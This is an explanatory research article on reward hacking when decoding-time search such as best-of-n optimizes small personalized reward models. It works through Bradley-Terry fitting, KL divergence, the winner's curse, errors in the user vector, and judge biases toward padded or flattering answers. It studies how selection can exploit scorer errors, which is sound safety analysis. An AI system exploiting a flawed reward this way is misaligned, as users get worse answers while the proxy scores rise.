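# Reward hacking when search at decoding time optimizes small personalized reward models

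## Reward models, reference models and search at decoding time

Developers can adapt a language model to one person's taste without changing the model. A second model, usually much smaller, learns from that person's choices to score answers, and a search procedure then looks for answers that score well. The score is only an estimate of what the person wants, so if the search optimizes the score too strongly, the answers get worse while their scores keep rising. Researchers call this failure reward hacking.

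Suppose a user compares fifteen pairs of answers and picks the better one in each. A small model learns from these picks. When the user asks a new question, the system draws 64 answers from an ordinary language model and shows the one that the small model scores highest. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, tested a similar method with 28 volunteers, mostly graduate students. Each volunteer saw 30 prompts with two answers apiece. The system learned the volunteer's preferences from the first fifteen picks. In the other fifteen pairs, one answer came straight from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other was a revision of it that the system had selected from a large pool to suit the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the personalized answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

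### From comparisons to scores

The reference model is an ordinary language model whose weights stay fixed. For a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$, and it produces an answer by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

The reward model is a function $r(x,y)$ that assigns a single number to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Engineers usually build one from a language model by adding a final layer that outputs a number instead of a next token. In a personalized reward model, some of the parameters or inputs are specific to one user, so the same answer can get different scores for different users.

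Users supply choices, though, and not numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns a difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Under this formula, a user will pick an answer that scores one point lower about a quarter of the time, so a single comparison is weak evidence of the user's preferences.

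Bradley-Terry training uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes no prediction. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) point out in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* that the training therefore fixes scores only up to a shift that can vary from prompt to prompt. This shift doesn't affect how the system ranks 64 answers to one question, but it matters to anyone who wants to read a score by itself, because a 3 on one prompt need not mean a happier user than a 2 on another.

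### Proxy, true and gold reward

The search maximizes the learned score, which is the proxy reward. The true reward is how much the user would value an answer, and the system almost never observes it. For example, a user who sees only one of 64 answers doesn't rate the other 63.

To measure how far a proxy reward diverges from human preferences, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. This model had six billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then optimize against a proxy and track the gold score at every stage without more human labelling. However, the gold model is itself a learned model, so this method can't detect errors that it shares with the proxy.

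Some work on personalization instead uses text that the user wrote as a stand-in. Ma and colleagues scored candidate answers by ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, against the user's own headline, review or other text. This ties the measurement to a real person, but only through wording. The candidate with the highest ROUGE-L score out of 64 also had the highest score on BLEU, another overlap measure, in only 12% to 37% of cases, depending on the dataset.

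### Three ways to search, and a measure of distance

Best-of-n draws $n$ complete answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The opening case is best-of-64.

Reward-guided decoding applies the reward at every token instead. In the version by Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, each of the likeliest next tokens $v$ gets the score

$$s(v) = \text{LM}(v \mid x_{<t}) + w \cdot r([x_{<t}, v])$$

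where the first term is the reference model's own score for the token, the second is the reward for the text so far with that token added, and $w$ sets the balance between them. At $w = 0$ the method reduces to ordinary decoding.

Beam search and tree search work on longer pieces of text. They keep several unfinished answers, score them with a process reward model (one that scores text step by step), extend the highest-scoring ones and drop the rest. Tree search can also return to a branch it left earlier.

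Each method shifts the distribution of answers away from the reference model's, and the standard measure of the shift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose the reference model gives only two kinds of answer, chatty ones with probability 0.9 and curt ones with probability 0.1, and the search makes them equally likely. The divergence is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.1) = -0.29 + 0.80$, or about 0.51 nats. If the search continues until curt answers have probability 0.9, the divergence rises to 1.76 nats. If the reward model always scores curt answers higher, best-of-n needs only about seven draws to reach the even split and 22 to reach the 90% share.

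For real answers, where scores rarely tie, Gao and colleagues compute the divergence of best-of-n as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 3.2 nats for 64 draws and 10 nats for 60,000. Divergence measures how much the search changes the distribution of answers, not whether the change is harmful. It would rise even if the search only swapped one phrasing for another that the user likes equally well. Gao and colleagues also warn against using it to compare different optimization methods, which can produce very different divergences for the same gain.

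Reward and distance together define a target. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, write out the usual objective, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, and its exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Sampling from this distribution directly would require summing over every possible continuation at every token, which is infeasible for a language model. The search methods are substitutes that require less computation.

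### Why adapt at decoding time

The older way to use a reward model is to train the language model against it with reinforcement learning. Khanov and colleagues observe that developers must repeat this training whenever the reward model changes, and personalized reward models differ for every user. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) consider a service with 1,000 groups of users and judge it infeasible to run reinforcement learning separately for each group. Search at decoding time instead uses one reference model for everyone, and only a small scorer differs between users. Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, share one network of half a billion parameters across all users and store only six or eight numbers for each person. Selection also works without access to the language model's weights, which Shenfeld and colleagues did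 not have for GPT-4o.

Search at decoding time can help only if the reference model sometimes produces an answer that suits the user. Ma and colleagues tested this by using the evaluation measure itself to choose among the candidates. The quality of the chosen answer kept rising up to 64 candidates on all three kinds of task they tried. When general-purpose reward models of seven or eight billion parameters chose instead, the best of them captured at most 23% of the available gain, and under 12% on eight of the nine datasets. The candidates therefore probably include better answers, but how much there is to gain is harder to say. A selector that uses the overlap score will also pick answers that overlap by chance, and the disagreement between ROUGE-L and BLEU suggests that there are many of these.

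One alternative is to fine-tune the language model for each user, in practice by training an adapter, a compact set of extra weights added to the shared model. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, count 4.19 million parameters per user in a standard private adapter, against eight in their own shared design. *SPRInG* (2026) puts one user's adapter at 6 to 12 megabytes, or 6 to 12 terabytes for a million users, and calls the per-user size practical. Training is a bigger obstacle than storage. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, note that fitting parameters to each user takes heavy computation, which the system must repeat as new feedback arrives, and that scarce feedback makes overfitting more likely. However, *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can draw on a user's entire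 history and helps more as that history grows. It therefore seems better suited to someone with years of saved writing than to someone with fifteen recorded choices.

The other alternative is to put the user's history, or examples from it, in the prompt. This needs no training, but the system has to process the extra text on every query. In *HyperHarness*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured about 32,500 tokens per query when the prompt included the raw history, and about 3,150 when custom code for each user retrieved only the relevant parts, with no loss in task performance. However, in *Beyond Retrieval*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the best number of records to retrieve varied from task to task.

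A model may also learn the wrong thing from the examples. Wang and colleagues put users' past comparisons in the prompts of reward models, then swapped the labels so that each rejected answer appeared as the chosen one. About 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same, although the labels now described a user with the opposite taste. That experiment tested reward models; for writing answers, prompting is a serious rival to reward-guided methods. When models had to write paper titles as their authors would, Rezk and colleagues found that prompting with retrieved examples beat every reward-guided method once the reference model had three billion parameters or more. At seven billion, the margin was about three points on ROUGE-1, another overlap measure (48.9 against 46.0).

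Search also takes extra time and compute. Best-of-64 generates 64 answers to show one, and Rezk and colleagues consider the delay unacceptable for personalized text. Ma and colleagues found that an eight-billion-parameter reward model takes about as long to score a pool of answers as the language model takes to write it. They propose a scorer of 1 to 30 million parameters that reuses the language model's internal representations. Scoring then takes almost no extra compute, but the language model still has to write the whole pool.

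### Reward hacking and overoptimization

Search also brings a risk that prompting alone doesn't, because it maximizes a learned score. Suppose the user in the opening case would rate the displayed answer 5 out of 10 on average with a single draw, 7 with best-of-16 and 6 with best-of-64, while the average proxy reward keeps rising. Going from 16 to 64 draws raises the proxy reward but makes the answer worse, which is reward hacking. Overoptimization is search continued past the point where the true reward peaks. Best-of-64 still beats no search in this example, so an overoptimized system isn't necessarily worse than an unpersonalized one. An inflated score isn't enough to count as reward hacking. At 16 draws the proxy may already overstate the improvement, but the user still gets a better answer than with a single draw.

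Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define reward hacking precisely for a search method with one setting, such as $n$, that raises both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence as it increases. Reward hacking occurs if, beyond some threshold, the expected true reward falls while the other two quantities keep rising. They compare the cause to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize. Instead of peaking partway, the true reward can rise throughout if the proxy is good enough, or fall from the first extra draw if the proxy is bad enough.

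Most writing on reward hacking concerns training, where the language model's weights change. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys that literature and describes models that learn to exploit a scorer's flaws as a general strategy, apply that strategy to other tasks, and adapt together with the scorer in ways that entrench its errors. Search at decoding time leaves the reference model's weights frozen, so an exploited error spoils only one answer, and setting $n$ back to 1 restores the original behaviour. Best-of-n is also limited to answers that the reference model would produce by itself, however rarely. The reward model has the same faults in both settings, though, and Gao and colleagues saw the gold score rise and then fall under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n.

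### Two senses of "small"

A personalized reward model can be small because it has few parameters or little data about the user. The two often go together, but they cause different problems. Ma and colleagues' scorer is small only in the first sense. It learned from 64 labelled candidates for every training prompt and has no parameters specific to any user. Enlarging it from 1 million to 30 million parameters changed its best-of-64 ROUGE-L score by at most 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

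A shortage of data is harder to fix. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and larger models did not need substantially fewer. Fifteen choices between two answers carry at most fifteen bits of information, whatever the size of the model trained on them. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each user, it needed more than 500 comparisons from that user to reach full performance. Few people will make that many, so practical designs learn most of the reward model from other people's choices and fit only a handful of numbers to the new user's choices.

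## Fitting a reward model to one user from a few comparisons

### A user vector times shared features

Suppose people judge answers by the same few qualities, such as length and formality, and differ only in how much each quality counts for them. A reward model can then learn the qualities once, from everybody's choices, and a new user only has to supply the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues build their method, PReF, on this assumption. A shared network turns a prompt and an answer into a short list of feature scores $\phi(x,y)$, and the user vector $\lambda_u$ holds one weight per feature:

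$$r_u(x,y) = \lambda_u^\top \phi(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

Training learns the features from a table of choices with one row per user and one column per pair of answers. A standard matrix factorization of the table gives initial user vectors and features, and further training adjusts both to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. Doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves all the scores unchanged, as does any other invertible linear transformation of the features with a compensating change to the weights, so a single weight means little by itself.

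The table is informative only if many users judge the same pairs, and real datasets rarely have this overlap. PRISM, a collection of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, lacks it, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a language model to simulate the participants and generate 50 choices for each pair.

To add a new user, PReF freezes the features and fits only the weights. Let $d_k = \phi(x_k, y_k^{+}) - \phi(x_k, y_k^{-})$ be the feature scores of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one in the user's $k$-th comparison. With $m$ comparisons, the fitted vector is

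$$\hat\lambda_u = \arg\min_{\lambda}\; \sum_{k=1}^{m} -\ln \sigma\big(\lambda^\top d_k\big) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\lambda\rVert^2$$

The first term falls as the vector makes the user's choices more probable. The second penalizes large weights, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly. This is ordinary logistic regression with six or eight unknowns, so it has a single best solution and takes almost no computation. To choose each question, PReF looks for the pair of answers on which the predictions of the still-plausible user vectors differ most. In tests on simulated users, fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

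*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same product of weights and features. Its features come from one trainable linear layer on top of a frozen general-purpose reward model. Each user's weights must be non-negative and sum to one, so the personalized score is a weighted average of shared base rewards. This constraint replaces the penalty because it keeps the weights from growing without limit. Adding a new user again requires one small fit with everything else frozen.

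### Five choices that fit many users

For example, a user might compare five pairs of answers scored on two features, brevity and informality. In every pair, one answer is both shorter and more informal, by one point on each feature. The user picks that answer four times and the other once.

The feature differences are then all $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, so the probability of these choices depends only on the sum of the two weights. Ignoring the penalty for now, the best fit gives the short, informal answer a probability of 80%, which requires a sum of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Every vector with that sum fits equally well, but the vectors disagree about a new pair in which the short answer is the formal one:

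| Weights (brevity, informality) | Short and informal beats long and formal | Short and formal beats long and informal |
|---|---|---|
| (1.39, 0) | 80% | 80% |
| (0.69, 0.69) | 80% | 50% |
| (0, 1.39) | 80% | 20% |
| (3, −1.61) | 80% | 99% |

A search that maximizes the first score returns the shortest answer in the pool, while one that maximizes the third returns the most informal answer, however long it is. The penalty breaks the tie in favour of equal weights because that vector has the smallest norm, not because of anything the user did.

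If the user picks a short, formal answer over a long, informal one in a sixth comparison, the data favour brevity but don't determine by how much. Without a penalty, the fit keeps improving as the gap between the two weights grows, so there is no finite solution. With $\gamma = 1$, the fitted model gives a 66% chance that the user would make the sixth choice again. The figure is 89% with $\gamma = 0.1$ and 97% with $\gamma = 0.02$, the penalty weight that Shenfeld and colleagues report. The model's confidence about this user therefore comes mostly from the penalty weight, which an engineer picked.

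### Inferring the vector with a network

In variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, an encoder network predicts a normal distribution over user vectors from a user's comparisons. A second network scores an answer given the prompt and a vector $z$ drawn from that distribution. All users share both networks, so adding a new user takes one pass through the encoder and no optimization.

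*Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) writes the training objective as the expected log-probability of the users' choices minus a penalty. The penalty is a weight times the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution over user vectors and a standard normal distribution. (The KL divergence used to describe search compares distributions over answers instead.) The penalty discourages overfitting, but the encoder can reduce it to zero by outputting the standard normal distribution for every user, while the scoring network predicts the average user's choices from the text alone.

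Kim and Kim call this posterior collapse and found it in VPL at every setting they tried on their harder dataset, which simulates four types of user. No dimension of the user vector changed with the user's choices, and accuracy was about 57%, the same as for one reward model shared by everyone. They also inverted all of a user's choices to simulate a user with the opposite taste, and a collapsed encoder gave both users the same vector. In their label-swapping experiment, Wang and colleagues found that reward models with the comparisons in their prompts were similarly insensitive to users' choices.

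Their remedy uses the same inversion during training, pushing the encoder to flip the sign of the mean when the choices flip and to leave the variance unchanged. They also allow distributions more complex than a normal one and let the scoring network adjust how much weight it gives the user vector. This version never collapsed in their tests and reached about 62% accuracy on the four-type dataset. Avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee a large gain in accuracy. On an easier dataset with two types of user, most of VPL's dimensions varied between users at one penalty setting, but its accuracy was only about 0.1 points higher than the shared model's.

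### Learning where to start

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, return to a weighted sum of shared features, with only two features in their main experiments. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, also learns a shared set of starting weights $w_0$. A new user's weights are then one gradient step away:

$$w_u = w_0 - \alpha \nabla_{w} \mathcal{L}_u(w_0)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_u$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the user's few comparisons and $\alpha$ is the step size. To mimic having few comparisons, training takes the step on 10% of each training user's comparisons, measures the loss on the other 90%, and changes $w_0$ and the features to reduce that loss. It gives more weight to users whose preferences the adapted model still predicts badly.

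On PRISM the step size was 0.001, so a new user's weights probably stay close to the shared start. This protects against overfitting but limits how much the model can adapt to a user with unusual preferences. Accuracy was about 38%, which is below chance, for the 10% of PRISM users whom the model predicted worst. Some of this shortfall is an artefact, because selecting the lowest scorers after a short test always produces a low average.

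### Using a language model as the judge

The remaining constructions fit no user vector. They use a language model's own judgement and adapt it with examples.

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that builds a reward model from a language model's internal activations. The method phrases each labelled example as a question about which response is better, or whether a response meets some criterion. It records the output of every attention head (one of the many parallel units in each layer) at the last token and averages these outputs over the examples. A trial-and-error procedure then selects the heads that matter for the criterion. To score a new answer, the system replaces those heads' outputs with the stored averages and reads the probability that the model's next word is "Yes". The language model's weights never change, so a new criterion requires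 only a list of heads and their averages.

On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the model's accuracy was 72.0% with no examples, 76.1% with twelve, and 77.2% with 130. These examples defined general criteria such as safety rather than one person's taste, so using the method for personalization is an extrapolation. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which rules out closed models.

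In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write a short description of the user from past comparisons and any stated preferences, then a weighted scoring rubric for the current prompt, and finally a score for each answer. The rubric can change with the situation. For example, a user might want brief answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual chat. The model can score answers for a new user without further training, as long as it has a history to read.

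To reduce noise, the system samples several rubrics for the same user and averages their scores. It also assigns the user to the nearest of 50 clusters, scores the answers using rubrics based on similar users' histories, and adds the average of those scores. Rubrics from similar users seem to help only in small numbers. On PRISM, accuracy rose from 65.3% with a single rubric to 68.1% with sixteen of the user's own rubrics and eight from similar users. It was 64.6% with sixteen of each, and 57.7% with eight from similar users and none from the user's own history.

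Even the lighter version of P-GenRM has eight billion parameters, and the model generates written reasoning for every score. At the best setting, it would have to generate 768 evaluations to choose one answer from 64 candidates by comparing them two at a time.

### How much personal data adds

The published accuracies differ. Bose and colleagues report that LoRe predicted 71.0% of new PRISM users' choices from fewer than four comparisons each, against 61.0% for a shared reward model. Cai and colleagues filtered PRISM by the same rule and got 63.1% for LoRe and 64.2% for the shared model. Their result calls for caution because they were promoting a rival method. But Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern on a version of PRISM that other researchers had filtered to keep difficult, highly personal choices. A shared model scored 63.3%, while VPL scored 58.3% and PAL, another method that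 represents users as vectors, scored 56.7%.

Meta Reward Modeling beat the shared model by 0.7 points on PRISM when both used the same underlying reward model. For methods that place users in a vector space, a gain of about one point from a few real comparisons is more plausible than a gain of ten. P-GenRM's lead is larger, two to nine points depending on the dataset and the number of rubrics, but it uses far more computation per score.

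### Which errors more comparisons would cure

The most obvious problem is sampling error. In the worked example, the sum of the two weights has a standard error of about 1.1 after five comparisons, so the user's real preference for short, informal answers could easily be anywhere from 57% to 92%. Fifty comparisons would cut the standard error to 0.35. More data from the same user reduces this error, but slowly, because halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

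More data doesn't help if it repeats what the model has already seen. Another 500 pairs in which the short answer is always the informal one would determine the sum of the weights on brevity and informality almost exactly, but not their difference. Similarly, more comparisons on recipe prompts may reveal little about how someone wants their emails written. The comparisons need to be varied. PReF tries to achieve this by choosing which questions to ask, but a system that learns from ordinary use has to take the comparisons that come up.

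Missing features are worse, because extra data can make the model more confidently wrong. Suppose the user prefers short answers because they contain fewer factual mistakes, and no feature tracks accuracy. The fitted model then rewards brevity, and more comparisons of the same kind make it more certain that brevity is what the user wants. But each added feature is another weight to estimate from the same few comparisons. Shenfeld and colleagues saw little benefit beyond six features with 40 comparisons per user, and Cai and colleagues saw little beyond two. Both measured average accuracy, though, and a feature that matters a lot to a few people would barely change an average.

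Noise from careless picks averages out over time, but noise from mood or context doesn't unless the model knows the context, and tastes that drift make old comparisons misleading. A test by Zhang and colleagues, in which OpenAI's o3 model predicted the choices in a sample of PRISM comparisons, hints at how noisy choices are. With no information about the user, o3 got 62.4% right. Accuracy rose only to 66.2% when they added each participant's own instructions for an assistant and ratings of what mattered to them, and had o3 infer a persona as well. Some of the remaining errors surely come from o3's limitations, but many of the choices may not follow from what people say they want.

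Cai and colleagues tested their model on a dataset of Reddit summaries in which the same paid labellers made repeated choices. They gave it 50 comparisons from each new labeller, far more than PRISM offers, but it beat a shared model built on the same features by only 1.2 points. A shortage of comparisons therefore can't fully explain such small gains. Labellers' tastes in summaries may not differ much, or their choices may be inconsistent.

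More comparisons from a user cannot correct a collapse onto the average user, because the encoder's output no longer depends on them. Fixing it requires retraining the shared networks. By contrast, deliberate shrinkage toward the population, as with a strong penalty or a small gradient step, has less effect as comparisons accumulate.

### What the volunteers' choices show

Some of these errors may have affected Shenfeld and colleagues' human study, in which 28 volunteers preferred the personalized answer 67% of the time. The features came entirely from 84 users simulated by GPT-4o, each with two traits, such as a taste for humour or for concise answers. It is encouraging that features learned this way helped real people at all.

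Some volunteers preferred the personalized answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. (The paper's breakdown by person covers 25 participants, not 28.) Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their small set of traits may have left out features that the indifferent group cared about.

Part of the 67% preference could reflect a general liking for revised or livelier text, because no volunteer saw a revision picked at random or picked for somebody else. The study shows that fifteen choices can be enough to help. It used a single procedure for picking from the pool and did not vary how hard it searched, so it does not show whether a pool ten times larger would have helped more or started to do harm. The candidates were written to show the same traits that the features had learned to score, so the pool probably contained few strange answers with high scores.

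### Biases that the user never taught

A reward model built on a language model also inherits that model's biases, and a few comparisons may not remove them. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* introduces PreferenceHack, a benchmark that tests for this with three text-only sets and three with images. Each set has 80 examples to learn from and 920 test pairs. Every pair contains a good answer and one that GPT-4o-mini wrote to exploit a known bias. In the text sets, the bad answer is a padded and repetitive summary, an unhelpful reply rewritten as a list, or a flattering reply with the useful information removed. The table gives the percentage of text pairs in which each judge preferred the good answer, where guessing would score 50%.

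| Judge | Padding | List format | Empty positivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.9 | 48.0 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no examples | 1.4 | 41.6 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 8 examples in the prompt | 8.7 | 47.4 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, activation reward model | 78.4 | 68.3 | 96.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, no examples | 14.5 | 44.9 | 59.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 8 examples in the prompt | 23.2 | 37.5 | 57.2 |
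| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, activation reward model | 49.2 | 79.9 | 90.1 |

Length is by far the strongest bias. Without examples, all three models almost always preferred the padded summary, and eight examples in the prompt barely changed that. The activation method did much better, although on LLaVA it only raised the length score to chance. These figures may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the "good" answers are summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts, and a reader could reasonably prefer five repetitive sentences to a cryptic one.

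In each set, all 80 examples showed the bias under test, and the biased answer lost every time. The benchmark therefore measures how well a judge can unlearn a flaw that someone has already identified and illustrated. A user's fifteen ordinary choices don't illustrate a flaw in this way. If they happen to favour longer answers for good reasons, they may even reinforce a bias towards length.

Cai and colleagues argue that personalization generally makes reward hacking worse. A personalized reward model learns from limited and possibly narrow feedback, so it is more likely to overfit or misrepresent what the user wants, and a system that maximizes its score can then find shortcuts the user wouldn't endorse. The worked example above shows how this could happen, since the score rewards brevity when the user only wanted a relaxed tone. But Cai and colleagues didn't test this argument. They measured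 only how well their model predicts choices between existing answers, and never used it to select or generate text.

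## How best-of-n sampling selects for reward model error

Cai and colleagues' argument can be examined without an experiment, because much of how best-of-n sampling behaves with a faulty reward model follows from its mathematics. Some reward model errors only waste part of the search, while others make the chosen answers worse as more answers are sampled.

### The algorithm and how far it moves the output

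Best-of-n draws $n$ complete answers independently from the reference model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, breaking ties at random. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying a user vector by ten makes the reward model's predictions more confident but doesn't change which answer best-of-n returns.

To see how strongly the procedure favours high scores, give each answer a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the reference model's answers that score below it. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank. The best of $n$ draws ranks below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so the winner's rank has density $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence from the reference model is then

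$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| Draws $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | Winner's average proxy score (standard deviations above the mean) | Chance that the winner ranks in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 47% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.83 | 92% |

The third column assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. Its values grow slowly with $n$, and no other search method could do much better at the same KL divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that for scores with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average gain in proxy reward is at most $\sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}}$ standard deviations. At the divergence of best-of-64, this limit is 2.52, and best-of-64 reaches 2.34.

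Mroueh also states that the divergence formula is exact when no two answers share a score, there are infinitely many possible answers, and the distribution of scores is continuous and strictly increasing. A language model with a length limit has only finitely many possible answers. For that case, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound and exceeds the true divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely answer. If that probability is one in a million, the error for 64 draws is below 0.01 nats.

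The formula is therefore reliable for most open-ended writing but not for prompts with only a few plausible answers. Beirami and colleagues found it noticeably too high at about 20 draws for the question "What is the capital of France?" If a reference model has only two possible answers, a chatty one with probability 0.9 and a curt one with probability 0.1, and the reward model prefers the curt one, picking the best of seven draws moves the distribution by 0.56 nats. The formula gives 1.09, almost twice as much. The true divergence in this example never exceeds $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats, regardless of the number of draws.

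The last column of the table matters more for reward hacking. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true reward of answers at proxy rank $u$. The average true reward of best-of-n is then

$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis on this identity. With 64 draws, the selected answer comes from the 1% that the reward model scores highest nearly half the time. Tests of a reward model usually average over ordinary pairs of answers, few of which include an answer from that top 1%.

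### The winner's curse

Gao and colleagues give an example of what turns up there. They asked a language model "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and let a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters choose among more and more answers. With ten draws it picked a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws it picked a pothole, and the gold score was 0.55. (The gold model evidently has faults of its own, since it scored the pothole above the sponge.)

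Best-of-n sampling is subject to the winner's curse, known from auctions. Even if every firm bidding for an oil field estimates its value correctly on average, the highest estimate is probably too high, because picking the highest favors estimates that err upward. Likewise, a reward model can be right on average about every kind of answer and still overrate most of the answers that best-of-n returns.

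The size of the effect is easy to calculate if the error is independent of quality. Let the proxy score be $S = R + Z$, where $R$ is the true reward and $Z$ is noise, both with a normal distribution and a mean of zero. Gao and colleagues prove that the expected true reward of an answer with proxy score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(R)}{\text{Var}(R) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

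Suppose the noise has three times the variance of the true reward. In units of the true reward's standard deviation, $\text{Var}(R) = 1$ and $\text{Var}(Z) = 3$, so the proxy has a standard deviation of 2. The best of 16 draws then has an average proxy score of $2 \times 1.77 \approx 3.53$. A quarter of that, 0.88, is true reward, and the remaining 2.65 is noise. A perfect reward model would get about the same true reward from the best of three draws.

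This much noise is not an extreme assumption. A proxy with these variances ranks two random answers correctly two-thirds of the time, which is within the range of the accuracies that researchers report for personalized reward models. (Those figures measure agreement with users' somewhat inconsistent choices, so the match is only rough.)

Further search widens the gap between the proxy score and the true reward. At 256 draws the proxy score averages 5.65 and the true reward 1.41, so the score overstates the true reward by 4.2 points, up from 2.65 at 16 draws. The user is still better off, because the true reward averaged only 0.88 at 16 draws. The average true reward is always a quarter of the average proxy score, which always rises with $n$. Independent normal noise therefore can't by itself cause the true reward to fall, however large the noise is. Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion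 and infer that the falls they measured must have another cause.

### Error in the user vector

A wrong user vector differs from noise because the same mistake affects every answer in the pool. Suppose the true reward is $\lambda^\top \phi$, a weighted sum of features, and the proxy is $\hat\lambda^\top \phi$, which uses the same features with estimated weights. Suppose also that the features are independent and normal with variance 1 across the reference model's answers.

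Split the true vector $\lambda$ into one part that points along $\hat\lambda$ and another at right angles to it. Best-of-n selects only for the features along $\hat\lambda$. In the direction at right angles, the winner is no different from a random answer and adds nothing on average. The expected true reward is therefore

$$V_n = m_n \,\lVert\lambda\rVert \cos\theta$$

where $m_n$ is the average maximum of $n$ standard normal draws (the third column of the table above) and $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. A perfect estimate has a cosine of 1, so the cosine is the fraction of the possible gain that the user receives. If the features are correlated, the correlation between proxy and true reward takes its place.

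This can matter a lot for the user who compared five pairs of answers in which the short answer was always the informal one. Four very different vectors fitted those choices equally well. Suppose that this user cares only about informality, with a true vector of $(0, 1.39)$, and that brevity and informality vary independently in the new pool.

| Estimated weights (brevity, informality) | Cosine | True reward, best of 16 | True reward, best of 64 |
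|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.39) | 1 | 2.45 | 3.25 |
| (0.69, 0.69) | 0.71 | 1.73 | 2.30 |
| (1.39, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, −1.61) | −0.47 | −1.16 | −1.54 |

A random answer has a true reward of 0 on this scale. The compromise vector, which the penalty on large weights selects, still achieves 71% of the possible gain. With the vector that rewards only brevity, the system generates 64 answers and the user gets one no better than average. Only the last vector makes answers worse than random, and they get worse with every extra draw. A poor estimate of a user's taste therefore mostly wastes computation, and does harm only when it points away from what the user wants.

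A negative cosine is most likely when the model applies the average person's taste to every user, as a collapsed encoder does. Somebody whose taste is the opposite of the average then gets worse answers from best-of-64 than from a single draw. If the estimation error is random, the cosine is roughly $\lVert\lambda\rVert / \sqrt{\lVert\lambda\rVert^2 + J s^2}$, where $J$ is the number of features and $s$ is the standard error of each weight. With six features, a true vector of length 1.39 and a standard error of 1, the cosine is about 0.49. Four times as many comparisons would halve the standard error and raise the cosine to 0.75.

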